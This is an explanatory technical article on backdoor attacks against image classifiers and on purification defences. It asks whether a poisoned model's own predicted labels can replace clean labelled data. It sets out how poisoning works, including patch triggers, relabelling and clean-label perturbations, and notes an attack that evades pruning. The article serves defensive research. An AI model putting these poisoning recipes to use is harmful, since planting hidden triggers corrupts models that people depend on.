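# Using a Poisoned Model's Own Predictions as Labels in Backdoor Defences

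## What is a backdoor, and why do defences ask for clean labelled data?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works about as well as one without a backdoor on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. The standard setting is image classification, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks on object detection, segmentation and video.

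Researchers have developed many purification methods, which remove a backdoor from a trained model. Most of them need a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, and labelling takes human work. The defender could avoid that work by using the predictions of the suspect model, the trained model that may contain the backdoor, as labels. This sounds reckless, because the labels would come from the model under suspicion.

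### How the attack works

CIFAR-10, a dataset widely used in backdoor research, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs, horses and deer, with 5,000 training images per class. An attacker might want a classifier trained on it to label every image with a small black-and-white patch in one corner as "bird", which makes "bird" the target class. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the patch on them, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back in the training set. Training then runs as usual, and the model learns what frogs and horses look like from the ordinary images while also learning from the stamped ones that the patch means "bird".

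Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*, using a classifier of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they tested on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On ordinary digits, the backdoored models' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, the models failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. The researchers also built a backdoored traffic-sign model and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

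The attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of the training data. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 75 stamped images (0.15% of the training set) were enough.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, write the attacker's training objective as a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{backdoor}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\Phi(x)),\,\eta(x,y))\big]$$

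Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct class, and $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label supplied with the image. The function $\Phi$ stamps the trigger on an image, and $\eta$ swaps the correct label for the attacker's, so in the running example $\eta$ always returns "bird". Training makes the sum as small as it can.

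The first term is ordinary training, which trains the model to classify ordinary images correctly. The second trains it to answer "bird" whenever the patch is present. The two barely conflict, because the patch marks which images belong to which term. Gu and colleagues observed this separation in one of their traffic-sign models, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was in the image.

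### Two numbers for judging a model

Someone can end up with a backdoored model through ordinary steps, such as paying a cloud firm to train a model or downloading a trained one from a public repository. The model can pass the natural check, which is to measure its accuracy on held-out images, because those images carry no trigger. They test only the behaviour that the first term of the loss trained.

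Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. With $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's predicted class and $t$ for the target class:

$$\text{ACC} = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) = y] \qquad\qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[\hat{y}(\Phi(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

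The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that really are of birds, since classifying a stamped bird as a bird doesn't count as a success for the attacker. Turner and colleagues include this condition in their definition, but Abbasi and colleagues do not. Without it, a model with no backdoor and ten equally common classes would have an ASR of roughly 10% from the bird images alone.

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor have an average ACC of 92.76% and an average ASR of 99.93% before purification. Purification should keep ACC about the same and push ASR towards zero. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a model that labels every image "frog" has an ASR of zero but an ACC of 10%. In *TARE*, an audit of how researchers measure the side effects of defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) therefore call for a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum attack success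 rate.

### Attacks that keep the correct labels

The recipe above leaves mislabelled images in the training set, and anyone who checks would notice a frog labelled "bird". To show how easily such images can be found, Turner and colleagues put 100 poisoned images into a training set of 50,000. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank the 50,000 images by how badly each label fitted. Someone who inspected only the 300 worst fits would have found about 20 of the poisoned images.

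Clean-label attacks avoid this. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives the current definitions. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class (birds, in the running example) and leaves their labels unchanged.

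Simply stamping the patch on correctly labelled images barely works. Even with a quarter of the target class stamped, Turner and colleagues got the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The model can recognise a bird without the patch, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise by adding a small distortion, computed to mislead a separate classifier, before stamping on the patch. A person still sees a correctly labelled bird, but the patch is now easier for the model to learn than the bird's own features. With 75 such images, the ASR passed 50% for half of the classes.

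An attacker can also do the reverse of a clean-label attack, leaving the images untouched and changing only the labels. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes two of these "clean-image" attacks in its tests. A poisoned example can therefore have an altered image with a correct label or an unaltered image with a false label, and both kinds of attack have "clean" in their names.

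### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature receives a finished model. Pang and colleagues imagine someone who has downloaded it from an untrustworthy platform and cannot see how the training went. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, add that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class. What the defender does have is a defence set, a small collection of clean examples with which to repair or test the model. It is too small to train a new model from scratch. (With enough good data one would throw the suspect model away and start again.)

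Pang and colleagues report that earlier methods usually need clean labelled data equal to 1 to 5% of the training set's size. For CIFAR-10 this is 500 to 2,500 images, and they gave every defence in their main comparison 2,500. More recent papers still make this assumption. Wei and colleagues report that most state-of-the-art purification methods rely on a small clean dataset, and they set its size at 5% in their own tests of seven defences. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues also start from a poisoned model and about 5% of the training data. Xu, Xu and Zhu, writing in October 2026, treat 5% as the standard budget. Some researchers have tried to use fewer examples, or none, but Wei and colleagues judge that these methods often have trouble with different kinds of model or with more sophisticated attacks.

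The size of the defence set affects accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu took models without a backdoor and applied a common defence that prunes neurons and then retrains the network on clean data. Clean accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points when 1% of the clean data was available and by 0.28 points when all of it was. The loss came from repairing a network with very few examples, so a defender who could collect more images by skipping the labelling might preserve more accuracy, provided the substitute labels were good enough.

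Researchers get correct labels for free because they take their defence data from benchmarks that are already labelled. For their main defence set, Wei and colleagues hold back 5% of a benchmark's training images, and Pang and colleagues set aside part of its test images. This may be why so few researchers ask whether the labels are needed. An end user with a downloaded model and no access to its training data would have to find the images and then pay someone to label them.

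### Two meanings of "clean"

Amula and colleagues define clean data as data "without trigger", but their repair method also requires correct labels. It trains the model with the ordinary classification loss, which compares each prediction with the image's correct class. It also uses the distance between an image's internal representation and a typical representation of that class.

Either requirement can hold without the other, as the running example shows.

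| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger-free image** | A frog labelled "frog": the example that defences ask for | A frog labelled "deer": an annotator's slip, or a model's mistake |
| **Image with the patch** | A bird with the patch, labelled "bird": clean-label poison | A frog with the patch, labelled "bird": dirty-label poison |

The two requirements also differ in how much work they take to meet. A defender who takes new photographs can be fairly confident that nobody has stamped a patch on them. That confidence seems reasonable for a small artificial patch, but it weakens when the trigger is an everyday object, such as the sunglasses that Amula and colleagues use in face recognition, because sunglasses appear in photographs without any attacker's help. Correct labels take more work, because somebody has to look at every photograph and know the answer. A defender who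 collects trigger-free images without an annotator stays in the top row of the table, but no longer knows which examples belong on the left and which on the right.

### Letting the suspect model do the labelling

A pseudo-label is a label that a model predicts and that someone then uses as if it were the ground truth, the class a reliable annotator would give. In what follows the model is the suspect model unless another is named. A hard pseudo-label is the single most probable class:

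$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

A soft pseudo-label is the full list of class probabilities a model predicts. For a photograph of a frog, it might be 0.85 for "frog", 0.10 for "deer" and the remaining 0.05 spread over the other eight classes. The hard label for the same photograph is just "frog", without the probabilities.

Pang and colleagues, who proposed repairing models without any true labels, tried both kinds. Their soft labels include a setting called the temperature, $T$. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, the probabilities become:

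$$p_T(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even, so the less likely classes carry more weight in any later training.

If a CIFAR-10 model with an ACC of 92.76% labels 2,500 trigger-free images like those it was trained on, about 2,320 of its hard pseudo-labels should be right and about 180 wrong. If the same images carry the trigger patch, an ASR of 99.93% means that nearly every label becomes "bird", and a defender who trained on those pairs would teach the model the attacker's rule again. The defender therefore needs trigger-free inputs, and the hope is that the suspect model can then supply the labels, so the defender doesn't have to obtain correct ones separately.

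## What does each defence use the labels for?

Purification methods use labels at different steps, some of which can work without them, so a wrong label does different damage in different defences. The mathematics of each method is enough to work out what should change when the suspect model's prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ replaces the true label $y$. Most of these effects are inferences, because the researchers who introduced the methods used true labels.

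### Fine-tuning

The simplest purification method is fine-tuning, which continues the suspect model's training on the defence set. It starts from the suspect model's parameters and lowers the average loss over the $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Nothing in this formula refers to the trigger. The method depends on the parameters moving far enough to weaken the link between the patch and "bird", while the labels maintain accuracy on the ordinary classes. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor best at a large learning rate (the size of each training step). Clean accuracy then falls to nearly zero in the first one or two passes through the data, before recovering to about 80% with 2,000 examples or about 60% with 1,000. At that learning rate the model must relearn much of its classification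 from the defence set, so its final accuracy depends heavily on the labels.

The effect of one label is visible in the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's raw score for class $k$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the label's class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each score against its derivative, so it raises the score of the label's class and lowers the rest. If the suspect model classifies an image correctly, $\hat{y} = y$ and training on a hard pseudo-label is the same as training on the true label. Suppose the model gives an image of a frog a probability of 0.6 for "deer" and 0.3 for "frog". The true label produces a derivative of −0.7 for "frog", so training strongly raises that score. The pseudo-label produces −0.4 for "deer" and +0.3 for "frog", so training reinforces the mistake.

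Soft pseudo-labels cause a different problem because they give the model nothing to learn. The derivative becomes $p(k \mid x) - q(k \mid x)$, where $q$ is the suspect model's original prediction. Fine-tuning starts from the suspect model, so $p$ and $q$ are equal at the first step and every derivative is zero. Effects such as random cropping of the images would still change the parameters slightly, but a defender who fine-tuned this way could end up with almost the same model, including its backdoor.

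Pang and colleagues get around this with knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The suspect model is the teacher. The student starts as a copy of it with some of the weights replaced by random values, and a larger share of them in the deeper layers. Training then minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p_T^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_T^{\text{student}}\,\big]$$

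where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. No true label appears in the formula. Pang and colleagues randomise the weights to break the connection between the trigger and the target class, but the step also makes the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, so the derivatives are no longer zero.

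A defender who uses pseudo-labels also has to record them before fine-tuning starts. With a large learning rate, the model's accuracy is close to zero for part of fine-tuning, and many labels recomputed during fine-tuning would come from that period.

### Pruning inactive neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on Gu and colleagues' discovery of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The defender runs trigger-free inputs through the suspect model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and fine-tunes what remains.

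The defender ranks neurons by average activation, which depends only on the images, but needs labels to decide when to stop pruning. Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that respond to neither ordinary nor triggered inputs, which changes little. The second removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary inputs, and the attack starts to fail. The third removes neurons that ordinary inputs use, and clean accuracy drops. Without triggered inputs, the defender cannot see when the second phase ends, and so stops once accuracy on a labelled validation set falls below a threshold. Liu and colleagues stopped after a drop of more than 4%, while Xie and colleagues allowed a 10% drop when they ran the method for comparison.

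With pseudo-labels, "accuracy" becomes the share of images on which the pruned model still gives the same answer as the original. Call this agreement $A$, and let $a$ be the original model's true accuracy on the validation images. The pruned model is right at least whenever the original was right and the two agree, so

$$\text{accuracy after pruning} \;\ge\; a - (1 - A)$$

If the original accuracy is 92.76% and agreement is 96%, the pruned model is at least 88.76% accurate. Accuracy can never drop by more than agreement does, so a defender who uses the same tolerance for both will not prune further than they would with true labels.

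The defender may stop pruning too early, because agreement with the original model's predictions can fall without any loss of accuracy. This happens when pruning changes one wrong answer into another, or even into the right one. In the attacks that Liu and colleagues reproduced, the success rate collapsed only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, so the backdoor may still work if the defender stops before then.

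The ranking needs no labels, but pruning alone can be evaded. Liu and colleagues built an attack that does this by concentrating the ordinary and backdoor behaviour in the same neurons, and they added fine-tuning to deal with it. A wrong label has the same effect in that step as in ordinary fine-tuning. Here, though, pruning has already changed the model, so soft pseudo-labels recorded before pruning would give non-zero derivatives, but they would mainly train the pruned model to behave like the original on trigger-free images.

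### Copying a teacher's attention

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) also combines fine-tuning with a second step. It first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the defence set. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model becomes the student. The student then learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer is most active.

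Suppose a layer produces 64 grids of numbers, each 8 by 8. Squaring every number and adding the grids together gives a single 8-by-8 attention map $\mathcal{A}$. The method scales each map to length 1 and measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}_{\text{teacher}}}{\|\mathcal{A}_{\text{teacher}}\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}_{\text{student}}}{\|\mathcal{A}_{\text{student}}\|_2} \right\|_2$$

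The student's full loss adds this distance, summed over several layers, to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\text{student}}(x),\, y\big) + \beta \sum_{l} \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

The attention term doesn't use labels, but they still affect the student directly through the classification loss and indirectly through the teacher, which learned from the same labels. If a photograph of a frog is labelled "deer", the error affects both models. Raising $\beta$ reduces the relative weight of the classification loss but makes the student depend more on the teacher.

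Li and colleagues tested weak teachers in these experiments, but not wrong labels. Some of the teachers were trained from scratch on 5% of the clean data and had accuracies of 61 to 65%. Against a patch backdoor, their students had accuracies of 75 to 79%, compared with 81% for a student of the usual fine-tuned teacher. A teacher's mistakes can evidently carry over to the student, though a teacher fine-tuned on labels that are 93% correct should be much better than these.

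A teacher that stays too close to the suspect model is also a problem. When Li and colleagues used the unmodified suspect model to teach a fine-tuned student, the ASR fell only slightly. If fine-tuning on soft pseudo-labels barely changed the teacher, its attention maps would nearly match the student's, and the attention term would start close to zero. Hard pseudo-labels and a large learning rate would make this less likely.

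Defences also use labels to choose settings. Li and colleagues suggest increasing $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, and they stop training when validation accuracy no longer improves. To choose $\beta$, a defender without true labels could measure agreement with the suspect model instead of accuracy, and the bound from pruning would still apply. Agreement is less useful for deciding when to stop, because it cannot show whether the student has become more accurate than the suspect model.

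### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial Neuron Pruning also removes neurons, but uses labels to choose them. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) made small changes to the neurons of three models, choosing the changes that most increased the classification loss on inputs without a trigger. The predictions of the model without a backdoor shifted towards a class unrelated to any attack, whereas the two backdoored models mostly predicted the target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that barely activate on ordinary images but can be activated by a suitable change to their weights.

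The defence gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $m$ between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). With $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the biases, it solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average classification loss on the defence set, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The inner maximisation searches for changes $\delta$ and $\xi$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that increase the loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the masks to keep the loss low both with and without those changes. In each round, the algorithm starts from a small random change, takes one step that raises the loss, and updates the masks. When the masks settle, it removes the neurons whose mask values are below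 a threshold.

The true label is part of $\mathcal{L}$, so both halves use it. The inner half uses it only to determine which class to move the prediction away from. If the model misclassifies a frog as a deer, the inner step with a pseudo-label moves the prediction away from "deer", and the prediction can still end up at the target class, "bird", and expose the backdoor. Misclassifying the frog as a bird is more of a problem, because the inner step then moves the prediction away from the target class, and the mask update favours neurons that support "bird", possibly including backdoor neurons.

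Images of real birds have the same effect even when every label is correct. In a balanced defence set of 2,500 images, about 250 are birds. If the 180 or so wrong pseudo-labels are spread evenly over the classes, about 18 birds receive another label and about 18 other images are labelled "bird", so about 250 images still have the unhelpful effect. This estimate fails if the suspect model's mistakes favour the target class.

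The outer half does use the label as a correct answer, so a wrong label there can preserve neurons that produce a mistake. However, the method has few masks to adjust. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and say the small number of masks lets the method work with very little data. Having few masks should also limit how closely they can fit individual wrong labels.

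Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) applies the same idea to the images instead of the neurons. It searches for one small change $\delta$ that raises the loss when added to every image, and retrains the model to classify the changed images correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The constant $C$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. As Pang and colleagues note, I-BAU solves the problem with an implicit hypergradient, a derivative that accounts for how the worst $\delta$ shifts when the parameters $\theta$ change. Pseudo-labels would enter both the inner and outer steps here too. The outer step changes the model's weights, not just a mask for each neuron, so I-BAU has more capacity to learn a wrong label than Adversarial Neuron Pruning does. The defender would also have to take the pseudo-labels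 from the original images, since $\delta$ may act like a trigger and change the predictions to "bird".

### Reconstructing the trigger

The danger of labelling images after changing them is even clearer in trigger inversion defences. These reconstruct something close to the attacker's trigger, add it to trigger-free images, and retrain the model to still give the correct answer. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies Neural Cleanse as the first method of this kind.

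Neural Cleanse treats each class $i$ in turn as a possible target class. For each one it looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the image, that together push trigger-free images into class $i$:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, i\big) + \lambda \|m\|$$

The second term keeps the covered area small. Making the model classify every image as "horse" should take a large pattern, but a small patch is enough for "bird" if the model has a backdoor targeting that class. A class with an unusually small pattern is therefore suspect. The search compares the model's output with the candidate class $i$, which the defender chooses, so it needs no true labels.

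The retraining does need labels. When Xie and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, they added the reconstructed trigger to 2,000 trigger-free images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on them for one pass. A defender using pseudo-labels would have to predict each label before adding the trigger, because with a good reconstruction the model would predict "bird" for nearly every image afterwards.

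Even labels predicted in the right order can be wrong. If the model misclassifies a frog as a deer, retraining teaches it to classify that frog as a deer when the trigger is present, which is wrong but still works against the link between the trigger and "bird". If the model misclassifies the frog as a bird, adding the trigger produces the same kind of example an attacker would use, a triggered frog labelled "bird".

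With 2,500 images and evenly spread errors, there would be about 18 such examples, or 0.7% of the set. Turner and colleagues needed only 0.15% of the training set to plant a backdoor, but nothing in their set contradicted the poisoned examples. The defender's set would also contain about 2,250 triggered images with labels other than "bird", which would contradict the 18.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called BTI-DBF, which uses labels earlier in the process. It splits the model into convolutional layers $S_a$, which turn an image into features, and final layers $S_b$, which turn the features into a prediction. It then learns a mask $m$ that separates the features for ordinary classification from the rest:

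$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot (1-m)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The label appears twice, with opposite signs, because the features that the mask keeps should lead to the correct class and those it leaves out should lead to a wrong one.

With pseudo-labels, the mask would keep the features behind the model's answers. This may do no harm when the model mistakes a frog for a deer, because the method is looking for the features that the model uses on trigger-free images, and those include the features that led to the mistake. With the true label, the mask would have to keep a subset of features that makes the model answer "frog", and such a subset may not exist. A frog mistaken for a bird is again the worrying case, because if backdoor features caused the mistake, the pseudo-label would help to classify them as ordinary features.

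The next step trains a generator, a network that turns an ordinary image into a triggered version. The generator learns to limit the change to the image, keep the ordinary features similar, and make the remaining features as different as possible. This step uses no labels, although any error in the mask still affects it. Finally, BTI-DBF retrains the suspect model to assign the true label to both versions of each image and to give the two versions similar features. A wrong pseudo-label would enter the loss twice, once for each version, but the part of the loss that compares features needs no label.

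### Wrong labels on purpose

The defences described so far use labels to preserve the model's ability to classify ordinary images. Xie and colleagues' method, BaDExpert, uses wrong labels to remove that ability while leaving the backdoor in place. It builds a detector that rejects triggered inputs while the suspect model is in use, rather than purifying the model.

The defender copies the suspect model and gives every example in the defence set the label of the next class:

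$$y' = (y + 1) \bmod C$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, numbered from 0. In CIFAR-10's numbering "horse" follows "frog", so every frog gets the label "horse". The defender then fine-tunes the copy on these labels for one pass at a small learning rate. The copy's clean accuracy drops by roughly 50 percentage points, but its ASR hardly changes. Xie and colleagues call the fine-tuned copy a backdoor expert.

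Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ in most of their experiments. At $10^{-3}$, the copy could lose its backdoor as well as its clean accuracy. They suggest that this explains the different result from SEAM, an earlier defence that also fine-tunes on wrong labels. In SEAM, that fine-tuning reduced both the backdoor's success rate and clean accuracy, and later training on correct labels restored only the clean accuracy.

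BaDExpert also uses an auxiliary model, which the defender makes by fine-tuning another copy on correct labels to weaken the backdoor. When a new input arrives, the suspect model predicts a class $\tilde{y}$, and the detector compares the confidence of the two copies in that class:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{auxiliary model's probability of } \tilde{y}}{\text{backdoor expert's probability of } \tilde{y}}$$

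For a frog with the patch, the suspect model predicts "bird". The backdoor expert also gives "bird" a high probability but the auxiliary model gives it a low one, so the score is low and the defence rejects the image. For an ordinary frog, the auxiliary model gives "frog" a high probability and the expert gives it a low one, so the score is high. The experiments used a slightly modified version of this ratio. The score uses the suspect model's prediction in place of a true label. The defender can also set the rejection threshold without true labels, for example so that it rejects 1% of the defence set.

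Pseudo-labels fit the backdoor expert surprisingly well. Its training labels are supposed to be wrong, so a mistake by the suspect model matters only if shifting the label happens to make it correct. This requires the predicted class to come immediately before the true one. With 93% correct pseudo-labels and the remaining 7% spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the probability is

$$\Pr[\hat{y} + 1 \equiv y \pmod{10}] = \frac{0.07}{9} \approx 0.8\%$$

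In a defence set of 2,000 images, about 16 would accidentally receive their correct label and the other 1,984 would receive a wrong one, as intended. Real mistakes are not spread evenly across classes, so the share of correct labels could be anywhere from 0 to 7%. For example, classifiers often confuse cats with dogs, but the shift would not correct those mistakes because the two classes are two places apart in CIFAR-10's numbering.

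True labels have a similar flaw. If the suspect model mistakes a frog for a horse, the shifted true label is "horse", which the model already predicts, so the example does little to remove the model's ordinary knowledge. Under the same assumptions, this also happens in about 0.8% of cases. Shifted pseudo-labels avoid this problem because they always differ from the model's current prediction.

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues compare three ways of choosing wrong labels: the shift, a random wrong class, and a soft label that gives the true class zero and every other class the same small value. They found that all three worked about equally well, and chose the shift mainly because its settings were easier to tune. This suggests that the exact choice of wrong label matters little. However, all three methods start from the true label, and the appendices contain no test with labels predicted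 by the suspect model.

The auxiliary model would be harder to build without true labels, because 7% of its pseudo-labels would be wrong and the shift would not hide these errors. Xie and colleagues show that a model repaired by another defence can replace the auxiliary model. A student distilled without labels, as in Pang and colleagues' method, might therefore work as the replacement, though this is also an inference.

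### Label dependence compared

The effects in the third column are inferred from the formulas. The last column lists only the labels that the named researchers used, so others may have tested pseudo-labels.

| Defence | Step that uses labels | What a wrong pseudo-label does there | Published test with pseudo-labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The whole training loss | Reinforces the model's mistake | Li and colleagues used true labels |
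| Distillation with partly random weights | None; the teacher's outputs replace labels | Passes the teacher's mistake to the student | Yes, by Pang and colleagues |
| Fine-Pruning | Stopping rule and later fine-tuning; the ranking uses none | May stop pruning early; reinforces the mistake in fine-tuning | Pang and colleagues used true labels |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Teacher's fine-tuning, student's classification loss and choice of settings | Reaches the student directly and through the teacher | Li and colleagues used true labels |
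| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Both halves of the min-max problem | Moves the search away from the wrong class; may protect backdoor neurons if that class is the target | Wu and Wang used true labels |
| I-BAU | Both halves of the min-max problem | Misdirects the search and trains the weights towards the mistake | Pang and colleagues used true labels |
| Neural Cleanse | Retraining; the trigger search uses none | Still opposes the backdoor, unless the wrong label is the target class | Xie and colleagues used true labels |
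| BTI-DBF | Feature mask and retraining; the generator's loss uses none | May count backdoor features as ordinary ones; enters the retraining loss twice | Xu and colleagues used true labels |
| BaDExpert | Backdoor expert (shifted labels) and auxiliary model (correct labels) | Usually harmless in the expert; reinforces the mistake in the auxiliary model | Xie and colleagues used true labels, shifted for the expert |

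## Why might a poisoned model's labels be good enough?

A backdoor should stay dormant on trigger-free images, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels on these images should be about 1 − ACC. If that share is small, training on pseudo-labels should have nearly the same effect as training on true labels.

Pang and colleagues rely on the first step when they argue that clean images do not evoke trigger-related behaviour. This is reasonable when the trigger is an artificial patch. But in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tied a backdoor to patterns that are common in ordinary images, and the backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation on clean data. The last step has a bigger gap, because even if pseudo-labels have nearly the same effect as true labels, true labels may not be what removes the backdoor.

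### How many labels would be wrong?

For a defence set of $n$ images, the expected number of wrong pseudo-labels is

$$n\,(1 - \text{ACC})$$

For Pang and colleagues' patch-backdoored CIFAR-10 models, this gives about 181 wrong labels in 2,500, which was rounded to 180 earlier. Another of their attacks, whose trigger changes from image to image, leaves ACC at 87.46%, which gives about 314. In a typical draw, the actual counts would differ from these by only about 13 and 17, respectively.

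The number of wrong labels depends more on the task than on the attack. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the patch-backdoored models have an ACC of 97.22% and would mislabel about 70 images in 2,500. On ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, ACC is 77.4% and they would mislabel 565.

These estimates assume that the defence images resemble the test images and that the model did not train on them. The model would mislabel fewer images from its training set, because it has learned to fit them.

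### What would true labels add?

Hard pseudo-labels differ from true labels only on the images that the suspect model misclassifies, so the difference between the two average losses comes entirely from those images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i \neq y_i} \log\frac{p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

With an ACC of 92.76%, this sum has about 181 terms. If an annotator labelled all 2,500 images, about 7% of the labels would differ from the model's predictions, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

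Those few images can still have a large influence on training. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every image it gets right, and that every mistake is like the earlier frog, which got 0.6 for "deer" and 0.3 for "frog". With true labels, the derivative for the label's class has a size of 0.01 on each correctly classified image and 0.7 on each misclassified one. These sizes add up to about 23 for the 2,319 correct images and 127 for the 181 mistakes, so the mistakes supply about 85% of the total.

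Hard pseudo-labels reinforce the model's mistakes instead of correcting them. A defender who uses them in place of an annotator's labels therefore loses most of the useful training signal in fine-tuning, even though 93% of the pseudo-labels are correct. How much this loss matters depends on whether that signal affected the backdoor.

### Random mistakes and a model's mistakes

Training is well known to tolerate a surprising number of wrong labels if they are random, and the theory of label noise gives the exact limit.

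Symmetric label noise means that each label is wrong with the same probability $\alpha$, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes. Let $r_k(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $\tilde{r}_k(x)$ the probability that its noisy label is $k$. Then

$$\tilde{r}_k(x) = \frac{\alpha}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\right) r_k(x)$$

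The noise adds the same constant to every class and multiplies the true probabilities by the same factor. As long as that factor is positive, the classes keep their order and the most probable class stays on top. The factor is positive when

$$\alpha < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. If 60% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, photographs of frogs still get the label "frog" 40% of the time and each other label less than 7% of the time. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove that, when the noise is below the limit, suitable neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise got close to 90%.

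Researchers have disagreed about whether the result covers cross-entropy, the loss that most defences use. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves robustness for a family of "symmetric" losses that does not include cross-entropy, and some later papers concluded that cross-entropy is not robust. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) calls this a misreading, because symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, and argues that cross-entropy tolerates symmetric noise up to the same limit. The formula above supports that view for large datasets, because a model that minimises cross-entropy on noisy labels learns $\tilde{r}_k(x)$, and $\tilde{r}$ has the same top class as $r$.

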